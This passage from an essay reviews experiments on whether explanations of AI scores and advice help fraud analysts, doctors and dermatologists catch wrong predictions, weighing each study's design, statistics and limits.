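This is the clearest support for disclosure among these studies, and it concerns the third source of error, a fact that the model lacks. The helpful information was which features the algorithm used, not a formula or an account of its reasoning. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants already knew which rating the AI lacked, and adding its reasoning made them correct less for the missing rating. A short list of what the score includes may therefore help more than a detailed explanation of how the score was produced. Both experiments used artificial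 tasks, though, and a list of 461 features like the one behind the Colorado child-welfare score would be much harder to use.

Reminding reviewers that a model lacks some information doesn't always help. For *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues recruited 664 people to predict house prices in a US town. Everyone saw a model's prediction and facts about each house, some of which the model didn't have. The researchers told some participants about these missing facts during their training. Others also saw prompts beside each house that named the missing facts.

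People who saw the prompts were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate overall. The work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suggests this may be because people who see a prompt still average the model's prediction with their own overall estimate, instead of adding the effect of the missing fact to the model's prediction.

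Among people with little experience of house prices, hearing about the missing facts only during training made predictions worse. The prompts beside each house offset this harm. A general warning in a training course may leave a new loan officer doubting every score without knowing which way to adjust it. If a note under the score of 17 says that it doesn't account for the employer's letter, she at least knows to read the letter.

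## Results with fraud analysts and doctors, and in pooled studies

Most people who guessed house prices or judged hotel reviews in these experiments don't do that work for a living. An experienced loan officer may get more out of an explanation because she knows which reasons make sense, or she may need it less. Researchers have tested explanations on fraud analysts and doctors doing something close to their normal work.

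### The same three analysts in two experiments

An online retailer uses a model to give each card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most payments that score below 500 and declines most of those above 617, and fraud analysts review the ones in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional analysts on these payments. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three analysts on payments they hadn't seen.

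The analysts always had the details of the payment, such as the addresses and the card's history. In some conditions they also saw the score, and in others they saw the score and a feature attribution. The attribution listed the six features that moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Both teams compared attributions from three popular programs, so the table gives a range for them.

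| Shown to the analysts | 2021: correct decisions | 2021: fraud caught | 2021: honest payments declined | 2022: correct decisions | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: honest payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Data, score and attribution | 56.5% to 59.7% | 25.6% to 31.1% | 10.1% to 12.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 38.4% to 40.5% | 8.0% to 12.1% |
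| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

In the 2021 experiment, seeing the score seemed to make the three analysts less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than guessing, since half of the payments were fraudulent. This drop was significant only by the lenient standard that Jesus and colleagues used (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.10). Attributions appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the study found no statistically significant difference between any attribution and the score alone.

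In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the retailer's actual fraud rate for reviewed payments, 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs. They also used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300. This time the score raised accuracy significantly, but adding an attribution made no significant difference to any measure of decision quality.

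### Why the conclusions changed

The fraud rate explains part of the change. Analysts approve most payments, and when few payments are fraudulent, most approvals are correct. We can apply the 15% rate to the 2021 results with

accuracy = 0.15 × (share of fraud caught) + 0.85 × (share of honest payments approved).

This gives 77% accuracy with data only, almost exactly the 2022 figure, but only 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with attributions. The score would still have looked harmful and the attributions helpful. The fraud rate therefore affects accuracy but doesn't explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other.

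The analysts' behavior must have changed too. When they saw the score, they caught about half of the fraud in 2022, compared with a quarter in 2021, and declined fewer honest payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial 50% fraud rate may have confused analysts who were used to seeing much less. The analysts had also gained practice from the 2021 experiment, and in 2022 they could hand over the hardest cases instead of guessing.

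The level of agreement among analysts also suggests that something unusual happened in the 2021 score condition. Jesus and colleagues gave all three analysts some of the same payments to see how often they agreed. The analysts agreed well above chance with data only, but no more than chance would predict with the score. The shared set was small, so this may be a fluke. Still, the apparent benefit of attributions in 2021 depends on a comparison with one poor batch of 200 decisions.

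Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this job. An analyst who approved every payment in 2022 would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would have caught no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated what mistakes cost the retailer. They value an honest $100 purchase at $400, because customers tend to return. They estimate that wrongly declining one costs $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and most come back, and that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. They then divide the total losses by the total value of the honest purchases.

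On this measure, the retailer lost 9.5% of the possible revenue when analysts had only the data, 8.9% with the score and 9.7% to 11.6% with attributions. None of the differences between the score and the other conditions was significant. Approving every purchase would have lost about 13%, if fraudulent and honest purchases were equally large. The score's gain in accuracy was worth little money because it came from declining fewer honest payments, and declining an honest payment costs less than approving a fraudulent one.

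### Missed fraud and reassuring explanations

The most worrying result in the 2022 experiment was a drop in the share of fraud caught, from 49.3% with the score alone to around 39% with real attributions added. The share was 38.7% when the attribution listed random features and 29.9% when it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of payment. If these differences are real, adding any list of reasons made the analysts miss more fraud, whether or not the reasons meant anything.

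However, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between real attributions and the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so a 10-point gap between two conditions has a margin of error of about 16 points. The 19-point gap for irrelevant features is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of five such gaps, and one of five will sometimes be large by chance.

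The order of the conditions is a further problem. All three analysts worked first with data only, then with the score, then with each attribution, and the random and irrelevant lists came last. The share of payments they declined fell from 22% at the start to 17% with the score and 12% to 16% in the later conditions. They may have become more lenient as the experiment went on, regardless of what was on the screen. A signal detection analysis that treats fraud as the signal also suggests this. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.16 with the score and 0.93 to 1.12 with real attributions, a difference well within random variation, but the threshold for declining rose from 0.60 to between 0.71 and 0.85.

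Attributions also made the analysts slower, at 58 to 67 seconds per payment instead of 51. These times count ten minutes for every payment an analyst passed on, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest was presumably reading time. Analysts also became more confident, although their decisions were no better. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real attributions.

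The analysts rated the information on the screen as much worse when the listed features were random or irrelevant, yet they made about the same decisions. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, while another read them carefully and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues think at least some analysts compared the values in the explanations with the rest of the data, which they might not have taken the time to do in normal work.

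This slightly favors feature displays, because such a check would have exposed Allegheny's false zeros. The analysts also asked for explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data, much as Fok and Weld recommend. But no one had planted a wrong value in the data, so the study didn't test whether the analysts would find one.

Neither experiment directly tests whether explanations help people catch a badly wrong score. The analysts mostly saw payments the model was unsure about, so the score didn't give them a clear recommendation to follow or override. If a false zero gave a fraudulent payment a score of 100, software would usually approve it without any analyst seeing the score or its explanation.

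### Doctors and deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants responded to confidently wrong advice. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

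Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with a model's ratings. The ratings came from an ordinary model for three of the six, and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. Malcom and Smith describe one such biased model in the University of Michigan's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers chose half of the clinicians at random to also see heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind the ratings.

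| Compared with 73.0% accuracy alone | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The improvement was 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). This interval rules out the heatmaps having prevented all of the harm, but they could still have prevented more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", which is slightly stronger than such a wide interval supports.

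This is still one of the best tests of the case for disclosure, because the clinicians had the patient's record, they were randomly assigned to see a heatmap or not, and the heatmaps contained a clue. According to Malcom and Smith, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to work out that a bright patch over a bone meant the model was guessing from age. Sarah Jabbour herself says that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A line reading "main reason: patient is over 80" might have worked better, since any doctor can see that age alone doesn't establish pneumonia.

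The result is also evidence against the worry that explanations make doctors more gullible. If heatmaps had made clinicians trust the biased model much more, their accuracy should have fallen further when they saw the heatmaps, but a further fall of more than about 3 points is unlikely given these results.

### Intensive-care doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions in cases with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis by choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors saw tables and graphs of each patient's data. For some patients, they also saw the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with the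 five features that had contributed most to the suggestion.

The AI's suggestion moved the average fluid dose by 90 milliliters an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. So the advice influenced doctors, but adding an explanation didn't increase its influence.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), by contrast, describes almost all types of explanation in the medical literature as changing how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right from wrong. The intensive-care doctors may have been an exception because the explanations they saw were weak. Some said that the listed features made no physiological sense, and on average the doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Alternatively, the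 suggestion alone may already have changed their prescriptions as much as they were willing to allow. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital can't learn from a satisfaction survey whether explanations affect prescriptions.

Since nobody knows the right doses, the experiment can't show whether doctors resisted bad suggestions. The same difficulty affects any hospital that relies on doctors to correct an AI in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the treatment that the researchers considered best in only 47.1% of complex sepsis cases, so a doctor's override of an AI in such cases won't always be an improvement.

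Nagendran and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, which did include intentionally poor recommendations. Explanations didn't protect clinicians from those either.

### Melanoma trials that disagree

Two skin cancer experiments from the same German research group reached different conclusions. In both, dermatologists looked at magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. They first saw an AI's diagnosis alone, then the diagnosis with an explanation that named features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns, and marked where they were. Unlike a heatmap, these explanations show what the software found as well as where.

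In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested 116 clinicians. Balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But the explanation raised the clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. They also agreed with the AI more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but not significantly (p = 0.13).

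Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each while tracking their eyes. This time the explanation raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The researchers think several changes may have helped. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists only had to diagnose, and the screen showed only the explanation the AI was most confident about, instead of all of them as in the 2024 version.

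The order of viewing may explain the 2025 result. The dermatologists all saw the same images twice, and the explanations always came on the second viewing. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. That makes memory a less likely cause, but the dermatologists could also have become used to the task or learned how far to trust the AI. The researchers could have separated the effect of order from the effect of the explanations by showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first.

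A rough calculation also suggests that most of the 2025 gain in accuracy came from dermatologists accepting more of the AI's correct diagnoses, and only a small part from catching its mistakes. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the AI 14.5% of the time without explanations and 12.6% with them, so agreement rose by about 1.9 points. With only two possible diagnoses, that rise and a 2.8-point gain in accuracy mean that they accepted about 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases and about 0.5 fewer wrong ones. This assumes that the cases with eye-tracking data are typical of the whole experiment, which may not be quite right.

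The eye tracking gives little evidence that explanations made dermatologists look more closely when the AI was wrong. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the number of points they looked at didn't differ significantly between the viewings with and without an explanation. The researchers warn that half of the lesions in the study were melanomas, whereas most lesions seen in a clinic are harmless.

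### What a review of 51 imaging studies counted

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement, and 24 of the 33 that measured trust reported an increase.

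The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes comparisons with AI that gives no explanation and comparisons with no AI at all. One study that it counts as a success for explanations mostly shows the benefit of the AI's prediction. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced it. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain. The explanation added only 0.8 points, which the review elsewhere reports as not statistically significant.

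The only study carried out during live clinical work was less encouraging. Its 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate AI's predictions with heatmaps while treating patients, but didn't change their diagnoses. In another study, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses worse. Both are among the eight studies that Ud Din and colleagues judged to have a low risk of bias. They rated 31 of the 51 studies as high risk, mainly because so few clinicians took part (the median was ten).

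Only six studies directly tested whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the images that researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them. Both studies in which explanations helped used designs meant to slow people down or show them contrasting explanations, rather than an ordinary heatmap. That fits the idea that one-sided explanations are part of the problem, but two studies are too few to establish it.

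The effect of explanations is hard to isolate in other reviews too. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, mostly covers AI systems that gave a diagnosis and its probability with no further reasons, so its average effect mainly reflects the advice itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that varied whether the advice was right and found that explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. But that measure combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, and the review also lists the study among three that found signs of overreliance.

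Some studies can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all of the advice in it was correct, so anything that made people trust the advice more would look like an improvement.

### Averages when errors are rare

Only a few experiments show what explanations do when the AI's advice is wrong. Heatmaps seemed to help slightly in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, while explanations seemed to do slight harm in the 2024 melanoma experiment. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of correct labels from 69.9% to 74.6% across both ways of presenting the AI's labels, while overrides of wrong labels went from 40.0% to 37.7%. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference for the radiologists tested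 by Spitzer and colleagues.

None of these effects on wrong advice is statistically significant, and they don't all point in the same direction. A pooled estimate would probably be close to zero, but that wouldn't prove explanations are harmless, because some displays could help reviewers catch errors while others make it harder.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% correct with help from a language model. When a physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. That average combines a rate of 92% when the model gave no supporting citation with a rate of 35% when it gave one. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when it came with a citation, 77% of the time compared with 34% without one.

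The researchers compared answers that had a supporting citation with answers that didn't, so the cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that people only need something easy to check. A citation is meant to make checking easy, but most of these physicians gave up a correct answer when the wrong one came with a source.

The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. Suppose a bank's officers review 1,000 scores, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, they catch 10 of the errors and override 60 correct scores, so 930 of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they catch only 4 errors but also override only 40 correct scores, so 944 decisions are correct. Accuracy rises by 1.4 points, but missed errors rise from 10 to 16. If each missed error does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct score, total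 harm rises by a quarter.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for right and wrong scores separately, but they also need enough wrong scores. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10-point drop in fraud caught, like the one in the 2022 experiment, they would need about 380 fraudulent payments per condition. Fewer than 800 payments per condition would be enough if half were fraudulent, as in the study by Jesus and colleagues, but analysts may behave differently when fraud is that common. At the real rate of 15%, researchers would need about 2,500 payments per condition, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues used. Each of the three analysts would have to work roughly 14 hours per condition, at about a minute per payment. If only 2% of cases were errors, researchers would need 19,000 cases per condition.
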